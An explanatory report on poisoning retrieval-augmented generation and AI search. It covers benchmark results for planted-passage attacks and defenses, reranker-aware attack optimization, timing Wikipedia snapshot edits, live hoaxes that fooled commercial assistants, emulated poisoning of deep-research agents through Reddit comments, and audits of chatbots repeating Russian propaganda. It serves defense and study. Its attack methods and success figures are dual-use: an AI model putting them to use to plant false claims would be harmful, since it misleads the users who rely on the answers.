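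*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 attacks on five question-answering datasets and ten expanded versions of them, and tests seven defenses. Seven of the attacks plant a false answer, three make the system refuse particular questions, and three make it refuse any question that contains a trigger. The attacker must know the question in advance for ten of the attacks and the retriever's parameters for six, but never needs the language model's parameters. By default, the system used the Contriever retriever and GPT-4o mini and read five passages per question. The lead author also led the work on CorruptRAG, one of the 13 attacks.

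Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of the Natural Questions targets, well below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported, although the benchmark used their code. Part of the gap comes from the model that writes the false claims: GPT-4o mini often failed to write convincing ones, and the success rate rose to 84% with GPT-4.1. The researchers estimated that attacking this dataset would cost about $10 with GPT-4o mini, $96 with GPT-4.1 and $390 with GPT-4, so almost any attacker could afford a better model.

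### More correct evidence in the corpus

For the expanded datasets, GPT-4o mini wrote 5 or 30 additional passages supporting the correct answer to each target question. The table gives attack success rates for black-box PoisonedRAG and for the prose version of CorruptRAG, which presents the correct answer as outdated.

| Dataset | PoisonedRAG: original / 5 added / 30 added | CorruptRAG: original / 5 added / 30 added |
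|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% / 11% / 3% | 88% / 50% / 20% |
| HotpotQA | 81% / 20% / 5% | 99% / 47% / 12% |
| MS-MARCO | 81% / 30% / 8% | 96% / 66% / 44% |
| SQuAD | 91% / 21% / 4% | 96% / 65% / 33% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 65% / 35% / 11% | 91% / 48% / 18% |

CorruptRAG's template version dropped from 89% to 14% and then to 0% on Natural Questions, although the paper's introduction describes it as the version that remains effective.

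The added passages work partly by pushing planted ones out of the top five results. CorruptRAG reached a retrieval F1 of 1.00 on HotpotQA, which is possible only if the researchers planted exactly five passages per question. With five planted and five retrieved, F1 equals the planted share of the passages the model reads. For PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, that share fell from 96% to 48% and then to 19%. At 48%, the attack succeeded 11% of the time, which fits the low rate that Chang and colleagues measured for plain false statements when half the documents were correct.

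The same calculation shows that the benchmark gave CorruptRAG five passages per question, although the attack's main claimed advantage is needing only one. CorruptRAG's 50% is therefore not a one-passage result.

Neither version of the corpus is entirely realistic. In the original Natural Questions corpus, most target questions retrieved only one passage that supported the correct answer, which may be typical of obscure subjects but not of well-covered ones. In the expanded versions, every added passage opens with a copy of the target question, the same technique PoisonedRAG uses to make its passages rank highly. Honest writers rarely do this except on pages of frequently asked questions, so the expanded corpora probably overstate how much ordinary good coverage protects a question.

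Zhang, Xin and colleagues suggest that an operator could add correct passages as a defense that needs few resources. The defense works only for questions the operator can predict, so it suits a customer-service assistant better than a general search tool.

### Knowing the question and the retriever

Attackers gained little in this benchmark from knowing a question's exact wording. When GPT-4o mini reworded each question before retrieval, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions stayed at 62%, while one version of CorruptRAG rose from 89% to 96% and the other fell from 88% to 83%. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that slight rewording greatly reduced the attack's success.

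Placing the questions in a conversation reduced attack success more. The researchers turned each target question into the last turn of a five-turn dialogue, with pronouns in place of names, and had the system rewrite it using the earlier turns. With GPT-4o mini, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 44%, and that of CorruptRAG's prose version fell from 88% to 48%.

The refusal rates from the same test are unreliable because the conversational system evidently failed on many questions even without an attack. For the three trigger attacks, no planted passage reached the top five, yet the system refused 20% to 73% of the questions, depending on the model.

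When the attacker knew the question, access to the retriever's parameters gave almost no advantage. White-box PoisonedRAG scored 64%, compared with 62% for the black-box version. Access matters more when the attacker can't foresee the question, but success then depends on how the retriever measures similarity. BadRAG, which needs the parameters but not the questions, succeeded 35% of the time on Natural Questions with cosine similarity and 81% with the dot product. For Phantom, a similar attack, the rates were 0% and 97%.

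### More elaborate systems

The benchmark also ran the attacks, without adapting them, against six more advanced RAG designs. These are the success rates on the original Natural Questions corpus.

| Design | What it changes | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG, prose version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | Nothing | 62% | 88% |
| AAR | Uses a retriever trained to work with unfamiliar language models | 66% | 89% |
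| SuRe | Drafts several answers, summarizes the evidence for each and picks one | 48% | 63% |
| Adaptive-RAG | Decides first whether the question needs a search | 55% | 83% |
| IRCoT | Searches again, using its own draft answer, if it has not found the answer | 60% | 87% |
| RQ-RAG | Splits the question into smaller ones | 70% | 73% |
| FLARE | Answers without searching and retrieves only if the model's confidence in its answer is low | 11% | 12% |

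Adding steps did not by itself protect a system. FLARE did much better because it often ignores the corpus, but this can also make it miss correct information there. When the corpus held 30 extra correct passages per question, FLARE answered 77% of questions correctly under the PoisonedRAG attack, compared with 89% for ordinary RAG. FLARE's approach also suits public facts that the model already knows, while companies often build RAG systems to answer questions about private or recent facts.

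The seven defenses gave mixed results on the same corpus. Filters based on perplexity and on embedding length left PoisonedRAG at 60% and 61%. Three methods that change how the model uses the passages reduced it to between 31% and 58%, and rewording the question did nothing. TrustRAG, which filters clusters of similar passages and then has the model consult its own knowledge, cut the rate to 5%. But accuracy under attack was 68%, compared with 82% for an undefended system that nobody had attacked, and the filter often threw out all five passages even when all were honest. (The retests of defenses cover these methods further, including flaws in the benchmarks that judge them.)

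The benchmark doesn't cover systems that also split documents into chunks and use a reranker, a model that reads the question together with each retrieved passage and passes on only the best few. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, added both steps. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 88% to 13%, and that of Joint-GCG, which optimizes text against the retriever and the generator at once, fell from 94% to 32%. PoisonedRAG's success rate never exceeded 17% across six models and three datasets.

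To explain this, they compared the retrieval score of a planted document's best chunk with that of the whole document. With chunks of 128 characters, roughly 20 words, the best chunk of a typical PoisonedRAG text scored only 32% as high as the whole text. A reranker also scores passages higher when they answer the question on their own, which a fragment of a false claim rarely does.

The protection failed against an attacker who planned for it. The researchers wrote texts in which each chunk makes sense by itself, then optimized them against a public reranker similar to the target's. These texts succeeded 92% of the time in the same GPT-4o test. The rate fell to 56% when the researchers left the reranker out of the optimization, and to 14% when they optimized against the retriever alone.

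The exact figures deserve some caution. The main comparison adds chunking and reranking together, so it doesn't show which of them stopped the older attacks. In the simpler system, PoisonedRAG had an 88% success rate while accuracy was 33%. These total 121%, so at least a fifth of replies must have counted as both the target answer and the correct one.

### Newer models

Zhang, Xin and colleagues repeated the Natural Questions test with ten models available in early 2025. PoisonedRAG's success rate ranged from 54% with GPT-4o to 76% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and it was 62% with GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed planted commands 65% of the time, compared with 83% to 94% for the other models. They single it out as markedly more resistant, but it was not more resistant to planted claims. PoisonedRAG succeeded against it 56% of the time and CorruptRAG's template version 85%, both within the range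 of the other models.

Evidence on later models comes from separate experiments with different designs, such as the health tests on GPT-5 and the building-regulations test on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes agents that search an invented set of websites, where one planted article is the top search result and accurate articles remain available. In one example, GPT-4o searched once, read the planted article and gave its false figure of $8.7 million with a stated confidence of 90%. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave the false figure. These examples show how the failure happens but not how often. Because the researchers put the article at the top themselves, the examples show only whether a model adopts a planted claim, not whether an attacker could get the article ranked first.

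Attackers' tools have changed faster than the test collections. *Divide and Doubt* (September 2026) uses GPT-5 mini to write its attack passages but plants them in the same frozen copies of Wikipedia that PoisonedRAG used. None of these newer experiments repeats the 13-attack comparison, so they can't show whether models have become harder to mislead overall.

### Who can write to the corpus

Every attack in the benchmark starts with the planted text already in the corpus. *ToxicRAG* explicitly leaves open whether real deployments give attackers the access needed to put it there. Zou and colleagues rely on the 6.5% estimate for malicious Wikipedia edits as evidence that such access is realistic, and Zhang and colleagues cite the same work in their CorruptRAG paper.

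*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines attacks on training data. Volunteers often revert vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but developers who train models on Wikipedia download periodic snapshots, which keep whatever an article contained when it was copied. The time of copying is fairly predictable, so a well-timed edit can survive in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it from the site.

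An edit succeeds only if it arrives before the copying and lasts until then. The estimated share of successful edits is therefore

share = average over all articles of [1 if the edit arrives in time, otherwise 0] × (1 − probability that someone has already reverted it)

Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history to estimate how likely an edit was to be reverted. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. With the best timing, the share was 6.5%. Their assumptions were conservative, so the true share could be higher. They made no malicious edits because they considered them unethical, so the CorruptRAG paper overstates their work when it says they demonstrated the manipulation.

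The figure applies to a RAG system whose corpus is a Wikipedia snapshot, but only until the operator loads a newer one. The effect on a trained model could last much longer. The figure doesn't apply to a system that searches the live site, where an edit works only until someone reverts it and timing it to a snapshot doesn't help. The estimate also assumes that volunteers would treat planted text like past bad edits, but a passage that opens with a copy of a question would look odd in an encyclopedia, especially if there were five on one subject.

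Attackers' access varies greatly between kinds of corpus. Anyone can publish on the open web, but the page must then rank in search results and survive rebuttal. In a curated collection, an editor has to approve each document, but a dishonest insider is still a risk, as with the source list in the building-regulations test.

A shared company store falls in between. An outsider may be unable to add documents unless the system also indexes incoming emails, support tickets or uploaded files. But an employee can often add one and knows how colleagues phrase their questions. An internal price or policy may appear in only one genuine document, and the model has no knowledge from training to check it against. So once an attacker has access, a company store may resemble the original benchmark datasets more than the expanded ones.

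The evidence for this scenario comes from experiments rather than confirmed incidents. The survey by Xu and colleagues counts studies, not how often anyone poisons a real company's knowledge store. Public reports would also be a poor guide to how often this happens, because a company has little reason to publicize such an attack and may mistake its effects for ordinary errors. Researchers can look for tampering more easily in public data. Carlini and colleagues searched two large image collections for signs that someone had bought lapsed web domains to replace training images, and found none.

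### What a defender should assume

Security catalogues list the threat under different headings. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, lists RAG poisoning as a separate technique. The software-security organization OWASP has relevant entries on data and model poisoning and on vector and embedding weaknesses in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology puts the poisoning of a RAG system's knowledge base under indirect prompt injection in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. That heading could lead defenders to rely on filters that detect commands, which miss false claims that contain no commands. A catalogue entry shows that experts consider an attack possible, not that it is common.

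Researchers who study attacks usually answer complaints about realism by saying that defenders shouldn't count on an attacker's ignorance. The idea goes back to the 19th-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Xu and colleagues similarly recommend testing each RAG defense against an attacker who knows all of its non-secret details, and they found that few defense papers do so.

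This argument is right for testing a defense. Many retrievers and rerankers are public, and the experiment by Nie and colleagues shows how quickly a defense can fail once an attacker plans for it. A defense that works only against attackers who don't know about it may stop working once it is published.

The argument is much weaker as a way to estimate risk. Kerckhoffs' principle concerns what an attacker knows, not whether he can write to the corpus. Write access is closer to the key, since the operator can withhold it. A company deciding how much to spend on protection needs to know who can add documents, how many genuine passages cover the questions that matter, and whether users ask those questions in predictable ways. It can't infer the chance that someone will poison its assistant from an 88% success rate measured with write access already granted.

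## Field tests that plant false claims on the live web

Field tests include steps that laboratory experiments usually skip, such as publication and search ranking. Researchers were testing web content against AI search by 2024. Nestaas and colleagues wrote content that biased models' answers towards chosen products or sources, and Pfrommer and colleagues showed that adversarial text on a web page can promote a chosen source in conversational search. According to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), Nestaas and colleagues did not examine which pages AI systems read. The 2026 tests come closer to doing so.

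### An invented hot-dog champion

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship he had made up. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the claim appeared in Google's Gemini app, in AI Overviews (the summaries at the top of Google's search results) and in ChatGPT, but not in Anthropic's Claude. Claude may have been more careful or just slower to pick up the page.

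Germain says in *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, a radio interview on On Point, that at first the assistants' answers sometimes included a warning that the ranking might be a joke. After he added a statement that the article was not satire, the answers presented the ranking as fact for a while. The only assurance that the claim was reliable came from the planted text, as with the invented authorities in the one-passage attacks.

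An invented topic is the easiest case for an attacker, because no honest page competes with the planted one and there was no right answer for the models to learn in training. (A subject with few reliable pages is called a data void, which the audits of deployed assistants cover.) Google and OpenAI both told Germain, in effect, that nobody asks this question, and Gizmodo found that Google's data showed a flat line for search interest in the topic.

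Germain replies that companies use the same method on questions people do ask. Gizmodo lists some of his examples, including AI answers that repeated a cannabis brand's claim that its gummies had no side effects, and recommendations for Turkish hair-transplant clinics that came straight from press releases. These cases matter more than the hot dog test but are weaker evidence, because nobody compared the answers with and without the companies' pages.

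Another reporter, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, published an article claiming that she had won a later contest in Paris, but the assistant still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks his claim had gathered too much support by then, including his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to expose it. One failure is weak evidence, but it fits the laboratory finding that competing passages weaken an attack, even though the competing passages here supported an earlier falsehood.

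Germain says the false answer lasted for weeks. It changed shortly after he contacted Google, so the test doesn't show how long a claim would last if nobody reported it. The fix seems to have been narrow. He had published a second article about invented traffic police officers who were good at hula-hooping, and Google's AI Overview still presented them as real when the Scientific American host searched for them during the interview. On May 27, when On Point's host asked Google about the hot-dog champion, the answer called the story a deliberate hoax and cited Germain.

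### Google's revised spam policy

Germain followed up in spring 2026, reporting that similar tactics had appeared around medical supplements and retirement finance, as summarized in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026). India TV, which also relays the BBC's follow-up, describes signs that chatbots were adjusting, sometimes by adding warnings or leaving out questionable sites. OpenAI and Anthropic did not explain their defenses.

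By then Google had revised the opening of its spam policy to count "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam. Google finds sites that break the policy through automated systems and, where needed, human review, and these sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reported the change on May 15, along with Google's explanation that it wanted to make clear the policy covers all of Search. Google told the BBC that the change only clarified rules it already enforced.

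The new wording makes Google's position explicit but doesn't show that Google can detect the manipulation. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* describes earlier spam rules that Google introduced before it had systems that could enforce them at scale. Germain says he found a new case on the day the policy changed.

Lowering a site's ranking is a suitable penalty when the attacker owns the site, as in Germain's case, but for a planted forum comment it would punish the whole forum. Google's policy lists forum comments with optimized links as spam, but a comment can praise a product without a link. Manipulation is also hard to distinguish from ordinary marketing. On the same day as the policy change, Google (2026) announced a guide for website owners who want their content to appear in its AI features.

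### Reddit groups that write for machines

Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai openly post absurd, false stories in the hope that AI systems will absorb them. The group started in January 2026 and had about 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* quotes one headline claiming that US regulators had legally classified vanilla soy lattes as three bean soup.

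In the best-documented case, Search Assist, the AI answer feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo, told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026. A post in the group had claimed that Vice President JD Vance infected him by biting him. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that the answer cited a false article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo corrected the answer and said someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist.

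The company has confirmed the false answer and the manipulation, but the link to r/poisonai comes from press reports. The answer did not cite Reddit. The A.V. Club's *Pranksters successfully trick DuckDuckGo's AI into telling people Trump died of rabies* relays the claim that a fake news site, apparently run largely by AI, had published a story drawn from the group's posts. The joke then appeared in two apparently separate sources, which may have made the system more likely to accept it.

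A planted claim can work even on a heavily covered subject such as Trump. Most coverage of him predates his supposed death and so doesn't contradict it, as with the fake corrections in the laboratory attacks. But reports of what he did after June 7 would contradict it, and a system that checked recent news should have found some.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the movement's stated aim as spoiling the training data of future models. The rabies answer came through retrieval instead. Nobody has counted how many of the group's stories failed, so the success rate can't be estimated from this one success. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the group is clearly satire, which may protect human readers but not a retriever.

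Companies have a stronger motive than pranksters to plant claims. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* quotes moderators of the Reddit group r/biohackers, who say that sellers of peptides and hormone therapy had been secretly posting there so that chatbots would pick up their posts. The group then banned discussion of peptides, according to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. The moderators' account is good evidence that sellers tried this, but not that any chatbot repeated the posts.

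### The same editable pages, question after question

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech measured how much an attacker could gain from such pages. They studied deep-research agents, which split a question into many web searches and write a long report with citations. An attacker can't predict those searches, but if they keep returning the same Reddit thread, a comment in that thread could reach many reports.

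They define the recurrence of a page u over a group of questions Q as

ρ(u; Q) = (number of questions in Q for which the agent retrieves u) / (number of questions in Q)

One study ran 176 questions in 11 topic groups, such as canceling a Comcast subscription or finding Mexican food near Austin, through three open-source agents: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three searched Google through a commercial interface and wrote with GPT-4o mini. Recurrence is the share of questions for which an agent retrieves a given thread, so a thread retrieved for 8 of 16 questions has a recurrence of 0.5.

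User-generated content (pages on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, where anyone can contribute) made up 17% to 23% of the retrieved pages. More than half of these came from Reddit. At least one such page was retrieved for two or more questions in all 11 question groups with STORM, and in 10 of the 11 with Co-STORM and OmniThink. With STORM, the Comcast group had 48 recurring pages, while the group on weight-loss supplements had one. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions about comparing products.

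Two is a low threshold for recurrence, and the study's design makes overlap more likely. GPT-5.1 produced the questions by rewording a smaller set, so each group contains many versions of nearly the same request. The researchers also chose topics on which people tend to consult forums. Real users do ask the same thing in different words, so the figures represent those topics well, but they don't represent web questions in general.

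An attacker may not need to know which agent a person uses, because different agents can retrieve the same pages. Of the 54 pages that recurred for Co-STORM, 37 also recurred for STORM. However, the three agents shared a search provider, which would make their results more alike.

For two commercial products, the researchers could see only the citations. Of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations, 623 (12.1%) were to user-generated pages, including 19 to a single video on canceling a Comcast service. Only 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 citations (0.4%) were to such pages. Either it rarely retrieves them or it reads them without citing them, in which case it would still be exposed to planted claims.

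### How often the planted text reached the report

Zhang and colleagues considered it unethical to publish false text, so they emulated the attack with software that ran between the agent and the search engine. The software changed the real search results only if they included a targeted page. It then added a short passage to the text the agent received from that page, promoting an invented business or product. In the main test, they added about 13 words to a search snippet of about 25, so the planted words made up roughly a third of what the agent read from that page.

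In one example, text added to a Reddit thread recommended an invented Mexican restaurant, Sol Azteca. Co-STORM's report then listed the restaurant alongside real ones and cited the thread as its source.

As in the laboratory, success depends on both retrieval and adoption. Here E is the event that the agent's searches return the altered page, and M the event that the report mentions the invented name. No report mentioned the name without receiving the page, so

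Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M | E]

where Pr[M | E] is the mention rate conditional on the page being returned. For STORM, out of 100 reports, about 76 received the altered page and 37 mentioned the invented name. The overall rate is 37%, and the conditional rate is 37 out of 76, or 49%. Only the overall rate shows how many of the tested questions the attacker would have influenced.

| Test | Agent | Altered page returned | Mention rate, given that the page was returned | Mention rate, all reports |
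|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page, search snippets | Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| | STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| | OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |
| Three pages, full Reddit threads | Co-STORM | 36% | 53% | 19% |
| | STORM | 76% | 41% | 31% |
| | OmniThink | 62% | 30% | 18% |
| One page, 460 supplement questions | Co-STORM | 22% | 46% | 10% |

The paper's abstract does not keep this distinction clear. It gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text, but in the results these are the conditional mention rates for the one-page test. Across all reports, the mention rate was 22–37% and the citation rate was 34–61%. The abstract also attributes rates of 30–53% to poisoning an entire Reddit community, but these are conditional mention rates from the test with three altered threads.

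The researchers added the supplement questions after some Reddit groups reported real attempts at manipulation, and adapted them from posts in such communities. Once Co-STORM received the altered page, it named a nonexistent compound almost as often as before, but the page came up for only 22% of these more varied questions. Three times as many people would be at risk in the Comcast-style groups, mostly because the questions there are more alike. Even so, one altered page affected 46 of 460 reports on a subject where bad advice could hurt someone.

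Several choices affect the overall rates. The researchers picked the target pages from the agents' own earlier searches on the same questions, while a real attacker would have to guess them from ordinary searches. The snippet test also assumes that the search engine would display the planted words, although it might show a different part of the thread. The full-thread test avoids this assumption. It placed the planted text at the end of each thread, which made the attack harder, but the text still got through when it made up only 0.5% to 4% of what the agents retrieved.

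The real rate also depends on whether the comment survives moderation and enters the search index. If half of comments did both, STORM's 37% would drop to about 18%. Zhang and colleagues measured neither, but they mention an extreme case in which a single editor's hundreds of fake articles about Russian history stayed on Chinese Wikipedia for more than a decade.

A mention is a weaker result than the false answers in laboratory attacks. The invented restaurant only had to join a list, without displacing any fact, and because it didn't exist, no page warned against it. The attack did worse where the claim needed more trust. The conditional mention rate was 45% to 100% for a fake roadside-assistance service and 0% to 30% for a fake cryptocurrency. These single-topic figures are noisy. In two tests of 13-word texts on the Comcast questions, Co-STORM's conditional rates were 41% and 72%.

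### Source blocking and filters

Blocking eight user-generated sites stops this attack by removing its targets. In Co-STORM, blocking them cut the average number of pages per question from 12.5 to 10.2. The researchers conclude that blocking degrades the reports, but an automated quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and source diversity only from 0.604 to 0.585. They argue that these measures are poor at detecting the loss of first-hand experience, which is plausible but leaves the size of the real loss unknown. Blocking these sites also would not have stopped Germain, who used his own website.

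To test input filtering, they ran three detectors on 300 snippets containing planted text and 300 clean ones. The detectors rely on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. They separated the two groups only weakly, with AUROC values of 0.62 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The planted text was also more fluent than the genuine comments, so an ordinary filter that removes high-perplexity text would discard more genuine comments than planted ones.

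They also considered having a language model inspect each snippet. Checking only user-generated pages would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, and checking every page would add 33% to 61%. They don't report how many planted snippets the check would catch, so the study doesn't rule it out as a defense.

Output filtering looks for signs of manipulation in the finished report. Poisoned reports had an average embedding similarity of 0.86 to 0.89 to clean reports on the same question, while clean reports on different questions in the same group scored 0.72 to 0.80 against each other. Two clean runs of one question would have been a better baseline, because reports on the same question should resemble each other more anyway. The high similarity still makes sense, since adding one restaurant to a long report changes little of its text. A defender also wouldn't normally have a clean copy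 for comparison.

### Live planting compared with emulation

| | Germain's articles | The rabies story | Cornell Tech emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication and moderation | Real | Real | Skipped |
| Search ranking | Real | Real | Real for the original page, but ignores any effect of the edit |
| Systems tested | Commercial assistants | DuckDuckGo's Search Assist | Three open-source agents with GPT-4o mini |
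| Scale | Two invented topics | One known success, unknown number of failures | 176 questions, then 460 |
| Can others repeat it? | Not under the same conditions | No | Yes, though live search results change |

Germain's test followed a false claim from publication to answers in products that people use. He invented the contest, so the claim could hardly have come from anywhere else. But he could not repeat the test under the same conditions, because his reporting changed what the web contained about the topic. Journalists also have more reason to write about a trick that works than one that fails, so such attempts probably succeed less often than published reports suggest.

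The emulation lets researchers vary the text, the target or the agent while holding the rest of the setup fixed, and count the failures. Its main gaps are moderation, indexing and the commercial systems, which live tests cover. Zhang and colleagues could not change what the commercial agents retrieve without making the text public. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so the conditional rates may not hold for the models behind current research agents.

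Researchers could combine parts of both designs by inventing a series of harmless claims and publishing only some of them, with the rest as a control. This would still test only the easy case, because researchers can't ethically publish false medical advice to see whether an assistant repeats it.

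## Audits of what deployed AI assistants repeat

Researchers start with a false claim or propaganda source already on the web, ask commercial AI assistants questions, and count how often the material appears in the answers. The count shows what users may encounter, but not how the material got into the answers. Researchers mainly disagree about how it got there. Most of the audits concern Russia, and much of the disagreement is about one network of websites.

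### The Pravda network

According to EUvsDisinfo, Viginum, the French agency that watches for foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024 and named it "Portal Kombat". Researchers now call it the Pravda network, after the Russian word for truth. Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, puts its output at more than 3.6 million articles a year, in dozens of languages. Almost none of the articles are original, and the sites attract almost no genuine traffic, according to Riddle. Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, found that the German edition had published over 800,000 articles in three years and took 80% of its material from Telegram channels. The operator is Yevgeny Shevchenko, a web developer from Crimea with a background in search engine optimization. The EU imposed sanctions on him in July 2025.

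In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, proposed an explanation for why a network of sites publishes so much for so few readers. Its researchers found the sites so awkward for people to use that they inferred the main purpose was automated collection. They coined the term "LLM grooming" for mass-publishing a narrative online to influence what language models say.

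This motive is inferred from the sites' design, and others are possible. Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and a large article count would help with that. Leaked Russian documents give more direct evidence of intent. The Cipher Brief reports that their stated goal includes shaping what AI systems will later "know" about the war in Ukraine and NATO's role. The audits try to measure the actual effect on AI systems.

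### A third of answers, or a twentieth

NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites, published the first widely quoted audit in March 2025. It found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time, and that seven of them cited the network's articles (Daily Declaration, 2025). NewsGuard sells its ratings and data, so it stands to gain if AI developers decide they need help judging sources. This is a good reason to want the full list of prompts and the scoring rules, which NewsGuard did not include in its report, though it doesn't make the figure wrong.

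In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested how often chatbots support false claims and link to Pravda sites. On April 22, 2025, they entered 13 English prompts into ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 through the chatbots' public web pages. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known claims that major media had debunked, and five closely matched stories found only on Pravda sites, such as stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They ran each prompt four times per chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site.

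Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a link to the Pravda network to do so, and most answers with Pravda links did not support a false claim. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 supporting answers, but nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot, which must therefore have linked to the network in about 30% of its answers.

All 34 links appeared in answers to the ten narrow prompts rather than the three broad ones. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, where unreliable pages fill the results because better ones are lacking. They argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of prompts. If the links had been spread evenly, about eight would have come from the broad prompts, but three prompts are a small sample to generalize from.

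Their argument also assumes that grooming would work everywhere. A network that republishes everything will fill data voids without targeting them, and laboratory tests suggest that planted text does best where it has little competition. The links could therefore come from a grooming campaign that succeeded in those voids.

The gap between 33% and 5% has several possible causes. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and that it counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. The two audits also covered different sets of products. In a small test by NDR, answers to 2 of 30 questions cited the Pravda network.

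### Stories that almost nobody else reports

*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes how Demos, a British think tank, audited the reach of a single source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice (r-FBI), in July 2026. The r-FBI is a fake human rights organization under US and EU sanctions, founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group. The researchers took 50 narratives from ten of its articles, including a claim that Ukraine uses the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. They wrote prompts about the narratives in English, German and French, gave them to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, and collected 3,000 answers.

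Of these answers, 16.6% could serve propaganda because they endorsed the material or presented it uncritically as a legitimate part of a debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without telling the user that the source was under sanctions. The remaining 52% or so rejected or debunked the claim. The first two groups make up nearly half of the answers, but a combined failure rate would count leaving out the sanctions label the same as spreading a falsehood.

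Miller (2026), the lead researcher, reports in *AI Manipulation* that r-FBI's content appeared through 437 different links, on sites that reinforce one another so that one source looks like many. Главком's *Чат-боти почали поширювати російські фейки про Зеленського*, relaying The Times, describes three of the sites. One poses as a human rights group, another publishes many short news items that mention the group, and the third imitates a Western foreign-policy journal. Like the one-passage attacks, this network uses invented authorities, but it gives them websites.

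Miller also reports that 98% of the audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. This is weak evidence that the pages were designed for AI, because ordinary publishers who want readers to find them often allow the same. A comparison with ordinary sites would be needed to show that r-FBI's pages are unusual.

The Global Disinformation Index, which also compiles lists of sites for advertisers to avoid, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics it chose because reliable outlets hardly covered them. Its report, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), analyzed 128 answers from each model on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

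GDI counts an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer attributes the claim to a source or disputes it. Asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude replied, as a careful journalist might, that Russia's defense ministry said so, that all the reports it found came from Russian state media, and that it could not find independent confirmation. Mistral got the question eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence of a takeover to stating the takeover as fact.

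Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 48%. As a share of all 128 answers, the figures are about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral, which are better for comparison with other audits. If GDI asked every question eight times, the 128 answers cover only 16 questions.

### Questions in Russian

Two audits counted how often assistants cited state-linked sources, not how often they repeated false claims. For *Talking points*, an Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) investigation, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited a source attributed to the Russian state, such as a state broadcaster or a site tied to an intelligence agency. The rate differed little between languages, at 9 to 12 of the 60 answers in each, but the audit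 did not test Russian.

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom) in Riga, analyzed 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews. Sources that a hostile state owns or influences appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

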